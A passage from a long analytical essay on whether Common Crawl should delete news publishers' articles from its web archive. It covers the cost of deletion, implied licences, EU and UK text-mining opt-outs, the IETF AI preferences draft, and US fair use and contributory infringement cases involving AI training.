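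This grouping hardly changes the result for a large publisher. If 200,000 captures came in groups of 200, and each group went to a random segment, about 84% of the files would have at least one capture. With groups of 100, the figure would be 85%. A forum user, aziz (2025), searched the index for 20 to 50 million records from one crawl and found them spread over all 90,000 of its files (*Guidance on Making HTTPS Range Requests to Common Crawl*). This is weaker evidence of wide scattering, because so many records would reach every file under almost any arrangement.

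The grouping matters more for a small-town newspaper. If it had 150 captures, all in one segment, they would be spread across about 140 of that segment's 1,000 files. Under the assumptions below, Common Crawl could replace those files in about an hour on one processor core.

### What deletion would cost

Common Crawl has blamed cost, according to DCN, but it doesn't seem to have published an estimate. A rough one is possible.

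The WARC, WAT and WET files in the 200,000-capture example total about 93 TiB. If one processor core can read, edit and write 50 megabytes a second and costs five cents an hour to rent, processing these files would take about 570 core-hours and cost about $29. A hundred cores could finish in six hours. Processing the entire 10 PiB archive at the same rate would cost about $3,100. These estimates assume that Common Crawl does the work in the Amazon region where the files are stored, so it doesn't pay to move them out. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, processing the entire archive would use only about 2% of Common Crawl's cash at the end of 2024.

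A careful archivist would keep the old files until someone had checked the new ones, and storing these backups could cost more than the computing. At Amazon's list price, keeping a spare copy of the November crawl for a month would cost about $2,400. Doing the same for every crawl in turn would cost about $225,000, or roughly a quarter of that if each check took a week. Amazon sponsors the storage and might not charge for this. Common Crawl would eventually have to delete the backups to meet DCN's demand.

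Staff time is harder to estimate. Someone would have to write the program, clean up the publishers' lists of domains and check the results. The program would also need a second version for Common Crawl's early crawls, which are stored in ARC, the format that came before WARC. Small errors are likely too. In *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?* (2024), a thread on Common Crawl's forum, Jason Boxman reported that after he combined downloaded records into a larger WARC file, a few of them failed their checksums. Copying the compressed records without unpacking them should avoid this. The work might occupy one or two engineers for several months, a serious commitment for such a small organisation.

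Common Crawl could save a great deal of computing by handling removal requests together. Removing one publisher's 200,000 captures from a crawl would mean replacing 86% of the crawl's files. A second publisher of the same size would raise that to 98%, and further publishers would add almost nothing. Common Crawl could therefore go through the archive once and remove the captures of every site in its opt-out registry with little more computing than it would need to remove one large newspaper. Repeating this for each new request would be wasteful, but Common Crawl could do it once a year.

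Skrenta's narrower point about the difficulty of real-time deletion is fair, but neither trade body's demands depend on it.

### How other archives handle removal

Other archives partly bear out Skrenta's claim that hiding pages is standard practice. One option Oury lists for an infected capture is to keep it but set the access software not to open it. The Internet Archive, which runs the Wayback Machine, lets website owners ask it to exclude their pages. According to its *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?*, owners give the addresses, the period to exclude and the dates when they controlled the site. Staff then review the request but don't guarantee the outcome.

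Hiding pages works much better for the Wayback Machine than for Common Crawl. People normally read the Wayback Machine's captures one page at a time on the Internet Archive's website, so they can't read a page that the site hides. Common Crawl gives everyone the files, so people can find pages in them without using its search tool.

Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, treats its contents as permanent but has a controlled way to delete material. Its *How to process takedown requests* describes a removal command that an administrator runs through a connection reserved for deletions. The command also saves "recovery bundles", presumably so that staff can undo a mistake. Common Crawl stores its data differently, so it couldn't simply adopt the tool, but it could adopt the procedure.

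### Copies outside the main archive

Even deleting articles completely from the files on Amazon would leave other copies, including a set that Common Crawl controls on Hugging Face. Common Crawl announced the first of these in *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available in a Hugging Face Storage Bucket* (2026), and by September the May and June crawls were there too. The April copy is complete, with WARC, WAT and WET files as well as the indexes. Common Crawl describes this storage as "mutable" and notes that it has no version control, so replacing a file would not leave an earlier version in the bucket's history. Hugging Face also keeps copies in three cloud regions for faster downloads, and Common Crawl would have to make sure those changed too.

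The Hugging Face copies are probably a minor part of the problem for publishers that blocked CCBot years ago. Their articles are mostly in older crawls, which Common Crawl had not put on Hugging Face by September.

Common Crawl does not control derived datasets such as C4 and FineWeb, so a publisher would have to ask each distributor separately to remove its articles. A single dataset can draw on much of the archive. *Creative Commons Common Crawl*, for example, has text from 52 crawls, though it is limited to openly licensed pages and probably contains few articles by DCN members. A distributor could filter out a publisher's pages by domain, but that would miss articles republished on other sites.

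Nobody can count the private copies of the archive. A full set of WARC files from the November 2026 crawl is about 88 TiB, which few people would keep at home. The WET files, which contain the plain text of the crawl's 2.2 billion pages, are 6 TiB and fit on a single 8-terabyte hard drive. Common Crawl could ask users to delete a publisher's pages from their copies, but it cannot check whether they did.

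Deleting articles from the archive would not change models that companies have already trained, such as GPT-3. To reduce the articles' influence on that model, OpenAI would have to retrain it without them or try to suppress their effect on its output, and Common Crawl can do neither. Deletion could affect later models, but only if their developers take the text from the edited files rather than an older copy.

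## Must publishers opt out, or must Common Crawl ask first?

DCN's lawyers object to publishers having to request removal. They write that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", which accurately describes the US Copyright Act. The Act gives the owner of an article the exclusive right to copy it, distribute it and authorise others to do either, and the owner keeps those rights without taking any action.

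But the sentence doesn't settle whether Common Crawl had to ask. Fair use doesn't require permission, and an owner's objection doesn't by itself make a fair use unlawful. Owners can also give permission implicitly, and the European Union deliberately allows some kinds of copying unless the owner opts out.

### When silence counts as permission

An implied licence is permission that a court infers from an owner's conduct. The best-known ruling on crawlers is *Field v. Google Inc.* (2006), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada. Blake Field, a lawyer and author, created 51 works in three days, put them on his website and wrote a robots.txt file that allowed every crawler. He knew that Google kept a copy of each page and offered it to readers through a "Cached" link, and that a "no-archive" tag in the page's code would turn the link off. He left the tag out and then sued Google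 for $2.55 million.

Judge Jones ruled that Google had an implied licence, because Field knew how Google would use the pages, knew how to prevent it and chose not to. He also applied estoppel, a rule that stops owners from suing over copying they encouraged by staying silent. He found for Google on fair use as well, so the result didn't depend on the licence.

The Association of Research Libraries (2007) thought the ruling gave libraries a legal basis for archiving websites, and that this basis was strongest for sites without a no-archive tag. A Pennsylvania court followed the ruling in 2008, in a writer named Parker's suit against Yahoo and Microsoft over their cached copies. According to Proskauer's *Parker v. Search Engines, Part II* (2008), the court treated his deliberate choice not to use robots.txt as conclusive.

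Common Crawl would find it harder to show that newspapers knew what they were permitting. A publisher whose site CCBot visited in 2012 may never have heard of Common Crawl. It could have blocked every crawler, but would have lost its place in search engines. It needed to know CCBot's name to block that crawler alone. A publisher that knew CCBot in 2015 as a crawler for a research archive hardly agreed to the training of chatbots that didn't exist yet.

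Another difference is that DCN challenges the scraping itself, while Field challenged only the copies that readers got through the links, not the copy that Google's crawler made.

The biggest difference is that Common Crawl left publishers' captures in its files after they objected. Google removed the links to Field's pages as soon as it learned of his lawsuit, and told him it did not want to show them against his will. Parker's case suggests that this difference matters. Out-Law News reports that the judge treated his silence as a licence but let part of his claim continue, because the search engines had kept publishing his work after he objected. On that reasoning, any licence The New York Times had given Common Crawl by its silence probably ended in July 2023, when the newspaper asked for removal.

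The case for an implied licence is therefore strongest where a publisher knew about CCBot, let it crawl its site and has not complained since. There are more such publishers now than in 2012, because the dispute has made Common Crawl well known in the news business. DCN's members can say that their trade body's letter was a complaint on their behalf.

### The Google Books settlement

Judge Denny Chin took a very different view of copyright owners' silence in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (2011), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Google had scanned more than 12 million library books without asking, millions of them still in copyright. Authors and publishers sued, and the parties proposed a settlement that would have let Google sell access to whole out-of-print books unless the owner told it to stop. Google would have paid owners 63% of the revenue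 and removed a scanned book within 30 days of a request. It would have needed the owner's permission to display a book that was still in print.

Chin rejected the deal, partly because it would have treated owners who never responded as having licensed future uses of their work. He called it "incongruous with the purpose of the copyright laws" to put the burden on owners when Google had copied their books without seeking permission.

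DCN makes almost the same argument. The settlement that Chin found unfair at least offered owners payment and a firm deadline for removal, and Common Crawl offers neither. An article that a newspaper still sells to subscribers is also more like a book in print, and even that settlement required asking the owners of such books first.

However, Chin was deciding whether a court could approve a private deal that bound a huge number of absent owners, not whether the scanning infringed copyright. The deal also covered sales of whole books, which Google's lawyer conceded the company would not have tried to defend in court. In 2013 Chin ruled that the scanning and the short search excerpts were fair use, even though Google had never asked the owners for permission.

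Both decisions come from district courts, so no other court has to follow them. Publishers can cite Chin's decision against the idea that silence means consent, and the ruling in *Field* depends on the plaintiff having known far more than most newspapers did. Common Crawl would do better to rely on fair use than on an implied licence.

### Europe's opt-out rule

In the EU, DCN's sentence is wrong about text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market has two exceptions for it. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online content, the owner should do this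 in an appropriate way, such as with a machine-readable notice. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), once the owner has reserved the right, a developer of general-purpose AI models needs the owner's permission to mine the work.

Both exceptions cover copying but not giving the copies to the public, and Common Crawl publishes whole articles. The exceptions are therefore more useful to a developer that trains a model on the archive than to Common Crawl.

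The leading case on them concerns LAION, a German nonprofit that built a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. LAION found the pictures through image links in Common Crawl's data, then downloaded each one to check that its caption matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over the copy LAION made when it downloaded one of his pictures from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading.

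A Hamburg court dismissed his claim in 2024 under the research exception. It didn't have to decide whether the agency's terms were machine-readable, but suggested they might be, since language models can understand ordinary sentences. The city's higher court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. As Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains, it held that both exceptions protected LAION, because a reservation in natural language wasn't machine-readable in 2021, when LAION made the copy.

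The higher court asked whether software could interpret the reservation well enough to skip the content automatically. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the answer depends on the technology of the time, and the court would probably not reach the same result for a copy made in 2025. Other courts have applied different standards. In 2024 an Amsterdam court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice, while a Danish court held in October 2025 that a ban in a website's published data policy could be enough. Kneschke's case is now pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*.

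Under the Hamburg test, a robots.txt rule that bars CCBot should count as a reservation, at least against copying by CCBot. A newspaper that until 2023 prohibited scraping only in its terms of use has a weaker claim against anyone who mines its older articles. The research exception might help a nonprofit like Common Crawl. But LAION qualified as an organisation that does AI research itself, and Common Crawl mainly supplies data to others. Common Crawl also distributes the articles themselves, while LAION's dataset linked to pictures on other websites.

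EU law could affect the archive more through its users. The AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also promised to use crawlers that follow robots.txt. That promise may not cover a company that downloads Common Crawl's files instead of crawling, but the duty in the Act is broader. The Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission asks them in its template to list large public datasets.

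These rules may change. The European Parliament declared them insufficient in March 2026, and the Commission is reviewing the directive. The EU's Court of Justice is also considering its first case on generative AI and press publishers, *Like Company v. Google*, which is partly about the mining exception. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google, reported that Advocate General Szpunar would give his opinion on 3 September 2026. The court had not ruled when the Commission replied to Parliament in July.

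### What Common Crawl told the UK

The UK allows text and data mining for non-commercial research but has no general exception like Article 4. In December 2024 its government proposed one that would let copyright owners opt out. Ministers later backed away from it, and no such exception appears to have become law.

*Submission to the UK's Copyright and AI Consultation* (2025), Common Crawl's blog post about its response, argued that a "right to read" should include a "right to mine". Common Crawl reasoned that people have always been free to learn from what they read, so a copy that a machine makes along the way shouldn't matter if the result doesn't reproduce anyone's protected expression. That is a serious argument for developers, but it is weaker for Common Crawl, because its copy is a permanent file that anyone can download rather than a temporary step in an analysis.

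In the full response, Common Crawl wanted the law to protect its collection of pages (the "point of ingestion") and to make developers responsible for respecting opt-outs when they use those pages (the "point of application"). It also objected to having to search websites' terms of service for reservations, and suggested charging a fee when an AI product makes money from the content. It wrote that removing data from the archive was not the most effective way to ensure responsible behaviour.

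Unlike a robots.txt block, this approach would let linguists keep using a newspaper's pages. But someone would need to tell AI developers what to leave out and check that they leave it out. In April 2026, NMA asked Common Crawl to warn users and to prohibit AI use in its terms, which was, in part, asking Common Crawl to apply its own principle.

Common Crawl also told the UK government that its archive supplied an estimated 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all of the world's large language models, but it gave no source for the figure. If the estimate is even roughly right, it supports applying opt-outs at the archive, where Common Crawl could do it once, instead of relying on every developer to do it separately.

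### What opting out can't do

Even if a publisher accepts the burden of opting out, blocking CCBot has no effect on older captures, and the publisher must choose among several opt-out signals. Keller (2026) compared these signals in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* and found no shared vocabulary. He co-edits one of the drafts he reviewed, the IETF's proposal. The table includes its latest version.

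| Signal | Who developed it | What a website can express |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | Web developers, later standardised by the IETF | Which crawlers may request which pages |
| TDMRep | A community group at the web standards body W3C | Whether it reserves text and data mining rights |
| Content Signals | Cloudflare, a network company | Separate choices for search, AI input and AI training |
| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | A group led by US publishers | The same choices and more, with licence and payment terms |
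| IETF draft of August 2026 | AI Preferences working group | Separate choices for AI training and search |

"AI input" means giving an article to an already trained model so that it can answer a question, which doesn't change the model. A publisher that refuses only training has not refused AI input, even though the model's answer may keep readers away from the publisher's site.

Hardly anyone uses some opt-out signals, and others disappear. Xue (2024), in *A Further Look Into the Prevalence of Various ML Opt–Out Protocols*, counted signals in data Common Crawl gathered before its late 2023 crawl. CCBot's name appeared in 364,942 of about 30 million robots.txt files, though a file can name a crawler without blocking it. Only 412 of about 31 million page records had a TDMRep header reserving rights. The company Spawning apparently closed in summer 2025, along with its "Do Not Train" registry.

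A stored page also doesn't reflect restrictions the owner adds later. A TDMRep notice present at capture stays with the copy. But if a newspaper first refuses AI training in 2026, a developer who downloads a 2019 crawl will find only the 2019 page and robots.txt file. The developer would have to look up the current rules for every domain in the crawl. A program can do that, but some domains will have closed or changed hands, and a new owner's robots.txt file is a poor guide to what the newspaper wanted.

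The Commission is studying a registry that could solve part of this problem. Owners would register a digital fingerprint of each work, which developers could match against their data. Out-Law News reports that a study for the Commission found the technology could recognise content that had been shared, reformatted or renamed. Fingerprints would also catch an article on a partner's website, where a domain-based opt-out fails. The Commission says such a registry must not conflict with the Berne Convention, the international copyright treaty, which bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration. DCN's complaint about opt-outs follows some of the same logic.

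### The unfinished IETF standard

Common Crawl's main answer to these problems is the IETF's AI Preferences working group. The group began in January 2025 and planned to finish that August. In September 2025 it moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The latest known draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), is dated 19 August 2026 and still has a notice that it doesn't reflect the group's consensus.

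Under the draft, a publisher could write `train-ai=n, search=y` to refuse use of its pages for training generative models but allow search. "Search" means an application that selects pages and links readers to them. This definition excludes AI summaries, but a search company could still train models on the pages if it used those models only for search. If two statements about the same page conflict, the more restrictive one applies.

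If the publisher states nothing, its preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should then assume. So even a finished standard would not settle whether silence means consent. Keller and Thomson also let developers decide whether to follow a preference, subject to applicable law.

Publishers also could not use `train-ai=n` to tell CCBot to stay away. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), the group confirmed that accessing a page and later using it are separate matters, and that its standard covers only use. This matches the division Common Crawl proposed to the UK. Common Crawl could archive the page and still comply with the standard, leaving whoever downloads it to honor the publisher's preference on AI training.

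Common Crawl wrote in March 2025 that it had been active in the group, but its influence on the text is hard to see. One of the August draft's two editors is from Open Future, a European think tank, and the other is from the browser maker Mozilla.

Publishers object that the draft covers too little. They wanted categories for AI input and for AI use in general, because generative AI arrived before they had any way to refuse it. In April some of them told the group that crawling for AI answers was replacing ordinary search traffic, citing garbled recipes credited to the wrong source. EDRLab, a digital publishing organisation, complained that the group spent its time on search and neglected the more important issue, AI input. Publishers also want to stay in search results while refusing AI summaries. Search engine companies replied that search now depends so heavily on AI that they can't separate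 the two.

Open-web and user-rights groups fear the opposite, that a broad "no AI" signal would in practice let websites control everything a reader does with a published page. Copyright has never given owners that much control. One participant in April argued that controlling the use of information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of publishing on the open web. Others wanted the standard to list uses such as academic research and accessibility, so that cautious libraries wouldn't treat a preference as a ban. Another participant replied that the IETF has no mandate to create exceptions. The group also argued over whether a website's terms of use should override its machine-readable preference, a question close to the one that divided the courts in Hamburg.

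Both sides have a point, and the draft's two narrow categories are what remained after the group removed the terms they couldn't agree on.

### The case for each default

The best argument for asking first is that the copier knows about the copying and the owner often doesn't. Common Crawl chose which pages to fetch and has an index of every capture, while a small newspaper had to discover that CCBot existed before it could refuse. Wrongly publishing an article is also harder to fix than wrongly leaving one out, because Common Crawl can usually add an article later but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

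The best argument for an opt-out is that nobody could build a broad record of the web by asking permission first. The November 2026 crawl covers 41.2 million hosts. At one minute per email, contacting them all would take one person more than 300 working years, and most would never answer. If Common Crawl treated silence as refusal, the archive would lose abandoned websites, small-language blogs and millions of other pages whose owners have no objection. The judge in *Field* likewise found that Google couldn't personally contact every website owner.

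That argument is much weaker when applied to the publishers in this dispute. DCN's members are large companies with legal departments, and Common Crawl could write to all of them in a day. It could ask the major news publishers for permission and keep an opt-out for everyone else. But the small-town papers that NMA listed would still have to opt out.

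## Would Common Crawl lose a copyright case in the United States?

If Common Crawl needed a newspaper's permission to copy its articles and never got it, the newspaper would have a good chance of winning an infringement suit, mainly because Common Crawl gives whole articles to anyone who wants them. DCN's charge that Common Crawl helps AI companies infringe is much weaker, because the Supreme Court narrowed that kind of liability in *Cox v. Sony* in March 2026. No US court appears to have ruled on Common Crawl's liability, so any forecast has to rely on cases about other defendants.

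The choice of court would matter. Common Crawl's address is in Beverly Hills, so a publisher could sue in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions bind the federal courts. Many publishers would prefer New York, because the Second Circuit has ruled against services that distributed full copies of other people's work, but they would first have to persuade a judge there that the court has authority over a California nonprofit.

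### Proving that Common Crawl copied an article

To prove direct infringement, a publisher has to show that it owns the copyright in an article and that Common Crawl copied or distributed the article without permission. The publisher doesn't have to show that Common Crawl meant to infringe or knew what AI companies would do with the text, so direct infringement is the easiest of DCN's charges to prove.

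Common Crawl could hardly deny the copying, since each capture records the article's address and the time CCBot fetched it. Distribution would be slightly harder to prove. Some courts, including the Ninth Circuit, require evidence that a copy actually reached someone, not just that people could have downloaded it. Download logs would help, and so would derived datasets such as C4, because an article can appear there only if someone downloaded it from Common Crawl first.

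The case would then turn on fair use, which Common Crawl would have to prove. The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copied work;
- how much of the work the defendant used;
- the effect on the work's market or value.

In *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?* (2022), a thread on Common Crawl's forum, its engineer Sebastian Nagel listed what the organisation does to stay within fair use. It takes only a sample of each site, obeys robots.txt and follows public links. It doesn't use cookies, fill in forms, run a page's JavaScript or disguise its crawler. These habits suggest good faith, but most of them concern how Common Crawl obtains pages rather than what it does with them afterwards. Sampling also helps less than it might appear, because each article is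 normally a separate work and Common Crawl usually takes all of its text.

### Search engines, lending libraries and archives

Common Crawl's best precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). The Second Circuit held that Google could scan more than 20 million books without permission to make them searchable. A reader who searched for a word saw at most three snippets from a book, each about an eighth of a page. Google also permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, and the plaintiffs' tests never recovered more than 16% of a book. The court stressed these limits because they prevented people from using the search tool in place of the book.

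The worst precedent for Common Crawl is *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2024. The Internet Archive scanned printed books and lent the scans for free, normally to one reader at a time for each printed copy that it or a partner library held. Four publishers sued over 127 titles. The court agreed that the lending was non-commercial but still rejected the Internet Archive's fair use defense, because the scans served the same purpose as the publishers' ebooks and could replace them.

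A third Second Circuit case falls between these two. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels and let paying clients search the transcripts and watch clips of up to ten minutes. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the court accepted that the service helped clients find material they couldn't easily find otherwise. It still ruled against TVEyes because the company gave clients nearly everything they might want from Fox's broadcasts without paying Fox.

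| Service | What it copied | What users received | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books | Whole books | Short snippets | Yes |
| TVEyes | Whole broadcasts | Ten-minute clips, for a fee | No |
| Internet Archive's lending library | Whole books | Whole books on loan, free | No |
| Common Crawl | Web pages, usually with the whole article | The same pages to keep, free | No ruling |

In what it gives users, Common Crawl looks much more like the Internet Archive's library than like Google Books. It goes further than either by letting users keep downloaded WARC files indefinitely, whereas the Internet Archive's borrowers had to return their scans.

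### The four factors applied to the archive

Under the first factor, judges ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original. Common Crawl can argue that newspapers publish articles for people to read, while it supplies pages for computers to analyse. Hardly anyone reads the news in WARC files, and linguists, economists and translation researchers use the pages for things no newspaper offers. But Common Crawl does little of this analysis itself. It adds crawl data and an index and passes on the article unchanged, so any transformation is done later by the people who use the pages.

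In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court told judges to look at the particular use the copyright owner objects to. A judge could therefore accept that CCBot may copy an article to build an index or to measure how the web changes, and still decide that Common Crawl may not publish the article for anyone to download.

Common Crawl has a stronger case on whether its use is commercial. It charges nothing, and in *Hachette* the court didn't treat a nonprofit as commercial merely because it asked website visitors for donations. A publisher would answer that Common Crawl is different because its donors include Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an obvious use for the data. That argument would be stronger with evidence that the companies received something in return for their donations.

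The second factor matters least. Copyright protects factual works such as news less than fiction, but Judge Pierre Leval, writing for the court in the Google Books case, said no one could seriously argue that this lets others "freely copy and re-disseminate news reports."

The third fair use factor, the amount copied, favours publishers. Google also copied whole books, but the court paid more attention to how little of them Google showed the public. Common Crawl would need to explain why its users need complete articles. Some do, such as researchers who study how reporters structure a story. Others could use word counts or short extracts, which Common Crawl could publish with much less legal risk.

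The market factor is harder to predict. Subscribers are unlikely to cancel because old articles are available in an archive that requires some programming to use. But publishers also license their back catalogues to databases such as Factiva and ProQuest, and more recently to AI companies. Amazon reportedly pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year (Novaknown, *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies*, 2026). *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp signed a deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. A free copy of the same text could reduce what these buyers are willing to pay.

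Common Crawl would reply that this reasoning is circular, because a publisher loses a licence fee only if the law entitles it to charge one. Courts have disagreed about this in the AI training cases.

On balance, the factors favour a publisher on distribution. Common Crawl would have a much better case if it kept its copies private or let only researchers use them under contract. In 2014 the Second Circuit approved HathiTrust, a university library project that let the public search millions of scanned books but showed them no text from books still in copyright.

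### What courts have decided about AI training

No US ruling on AI training concerns an archive like Common Crawl's, but how the judges treated different copies is relevant to it.

| Case | Court | Date | Training | Other copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Northern District of California | June 2025 | Fair use | Keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Northern District of California | June 2025 | Fair use on the evidence presented | Claim over sharing books with other downloaders continued |
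| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* | Third Circuit | September 2026 | Not fair use | Not the main issue |
| *In re OpenAI*, including the Times's lawsuit | Southern District of New York | Pending | Undecided | Undecided |

In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup found that training the Claude models on books was highly transformative. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent central library, and Alsup held that later training didn't excuse this. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

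Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company in *Kadrey*, but only because the 13 authors had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought other authors could often win by showing "market dilution", in which a model produces so much competing text that fewer people buy the originals. Both he and Alsup refused to count lost sales of training licences as market harm.

In the third case, by contrast, the defendant lost. Ross Intelligence built a search tool to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair use defence, partly because of the possible market for AI training data. The Third Circuit affirmed on 29 September 2026, in an opinion by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves. It was the first US appeals court decision on whether AI training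 can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, says the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance objects that the court did fair use a disservice and was wrong to protect headnotes that state the law in nearly the only way possible (*Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). The judges called it an "ordinary copyright case", which Law360 connects to Ross building a direct competitor (*3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). Common Crawl doesn't compete with newspapers for readers, so the decision threatens some of its users more than Common Crawl itself.

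### The New York Times case

The Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft is now part of a group of cases before Judge Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use and related claims without a trial, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. As far as is known, Stein had not ruled on those motions by early December.

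The news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). They argue that OpenAI copied complete articles for the same purpose as the newspapers, to deliver news. They also say the defendants' own experts admit that the models could have learned to generalise without news articles (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

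OpenAI answers that its models learn from articles and almost never repeat them. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The case is still disputed, but even if Judge Stein accepts this evidence, Common Crawl can't make the same argument, because anyone who downloads one of its WARC files gets the full text of the articles in it.

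The publishers have evidence of market harm from inside OpenAI and Microsoft. ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, wrote that OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive", and Microsoft recorded click-through rates to the Times's and Daily News's sites that were 83% to 93% lower for its Copilot chatbot than for Bing. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes the filings that contain this evidence. Because the evidence concerns chatbots, a publisher suing Common Crawl would still have to connect the harm to its archive, which is difficult when OpenAI also had other sources of news.

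Stein allowed 56 outside briefs. DCN and NMA each filed one supporting the publishers. The federal government supports OpenAI and Microsoft. It told the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad infringement liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side. According to Rijo, the foundation thinks training was probably fair use but a chatbot probably infringes when it fetches a web page and reproduces it in an answer.

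If Stein drew that line between learning from text and distributing it, OpenAI could win on training while Common Crawl could still lose. Common Crawl seems to accept a similar line. In its response to the UK government's copyright consultation, it agreed that copyright applies when an AI tool communicates someone's protected work to the public, such as by regurgitating a book. A publisher's lawyer would ask why an archive can offer an article without permission if an AI tool needs permission to repeat it.

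### Why a win for OpenAI might not protect its supplier

Common Crawl could argue that if OpenAI may lawfully copy a web page to train a model, Common Crawl may lawfully make the copy for it. The Google Books decision offers some support. Google gave each partner library digital scans of that library's own books, and the Authors Guild called this distribution. The court disagreed, reasoning that the library could have made the scans itself for a lawful purpose, such as search, and that having Google make them instead did not make them unlawful.

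The comparison has two weaknesses. Each library already owned the books, while most people who download Common Crawl's files have no rights in the articles. The libraries had also agreed with Google to use the scans lawfully, so the court could judge a known set of uses. Common Crawl doesn't know who many of its users are. Some may train models, and others may copy subscriber articles onto spam sites. A ruling in OpenAI's favor would cover only those who train models.

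A court might reject this argument, as the Sixth Circuit rejected a similar one in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996). A copy shop had sold students packs of photocopied readings without paying the publishers, and it argued that the students could have made the same copies under fair use. The court did not let the shop rely on the students' defence, largely because the shop was making money from the copies. Common Crawl isn't selling anything, so it is in a better position than the copy shop, but that doesn't make its users' purposes its own.

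If Stein rules against OpenAI, a judge could still find that Common Crawl may archive pages for research. But Common Crawl would lose one of its best arguments, that the best-known use of its archive is lawful.

### Responsibility for what AI companies do

DCN also alleges that Common Crawl supplied articles to AI companies knowing that the companies would reproduce them. This is a claim of contributory infringement, under which one party can be liable for another's infringement. A publisher would first have to show that an AI company infringed, and then meet the Supreme Court's test in *Cox*.

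Record labels had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The Court held that a provider is liable "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that its service was "tailored to infringement".

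All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but only seven joined the opinion, according to Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026). Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, thought the majority had gone too far. She wanted to keep an older test under which a defendant could be liable for materially contributing to infringement, as AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains. DCN's charge of knowing supply resembles a claim under that older test, but DCN sent its letter more than two months after the Court rejected that test.

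Common Crawl's archive is not tailored to infringement in the Supreme Court's sense. Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Resets Meaning of Contributory Liability in Copyright Cases* describes a service tailored to infringement as one with no substantial lawful uses, and researchers have used the archive lawfully for years. Publishers might have a slightly stronger case against the separate news crawl because it contains little except news articles, but researchers use that too.

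That leaves inducement, which means actively encouraging people to infringe. Publishers have plenty of evidence that Common Crawl encourages AI training. It has promoted the archive's role in training to the UK government and marketers. Skrenta has said that "the robots are people too" and should be free to read books, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*.

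But if training is fair use, encouraging it doesn't encourage infringement. Even if it isn't, Common Crawl could argue that it honestly believed it was, a view that two federal judges and the Justice Department have taken of at least some training. Patently-O notes that the Supreme Court tends to develop this part of copyright law in parallel with patent law, where an honest belief that the encouraged act doesn't infringe can defeat an inducement claim. The *Cox* decision may not extend that far. The belief would also be harder to defend if Common Crawl kept promoting its data for training after an appeals court had held that such training infringes.

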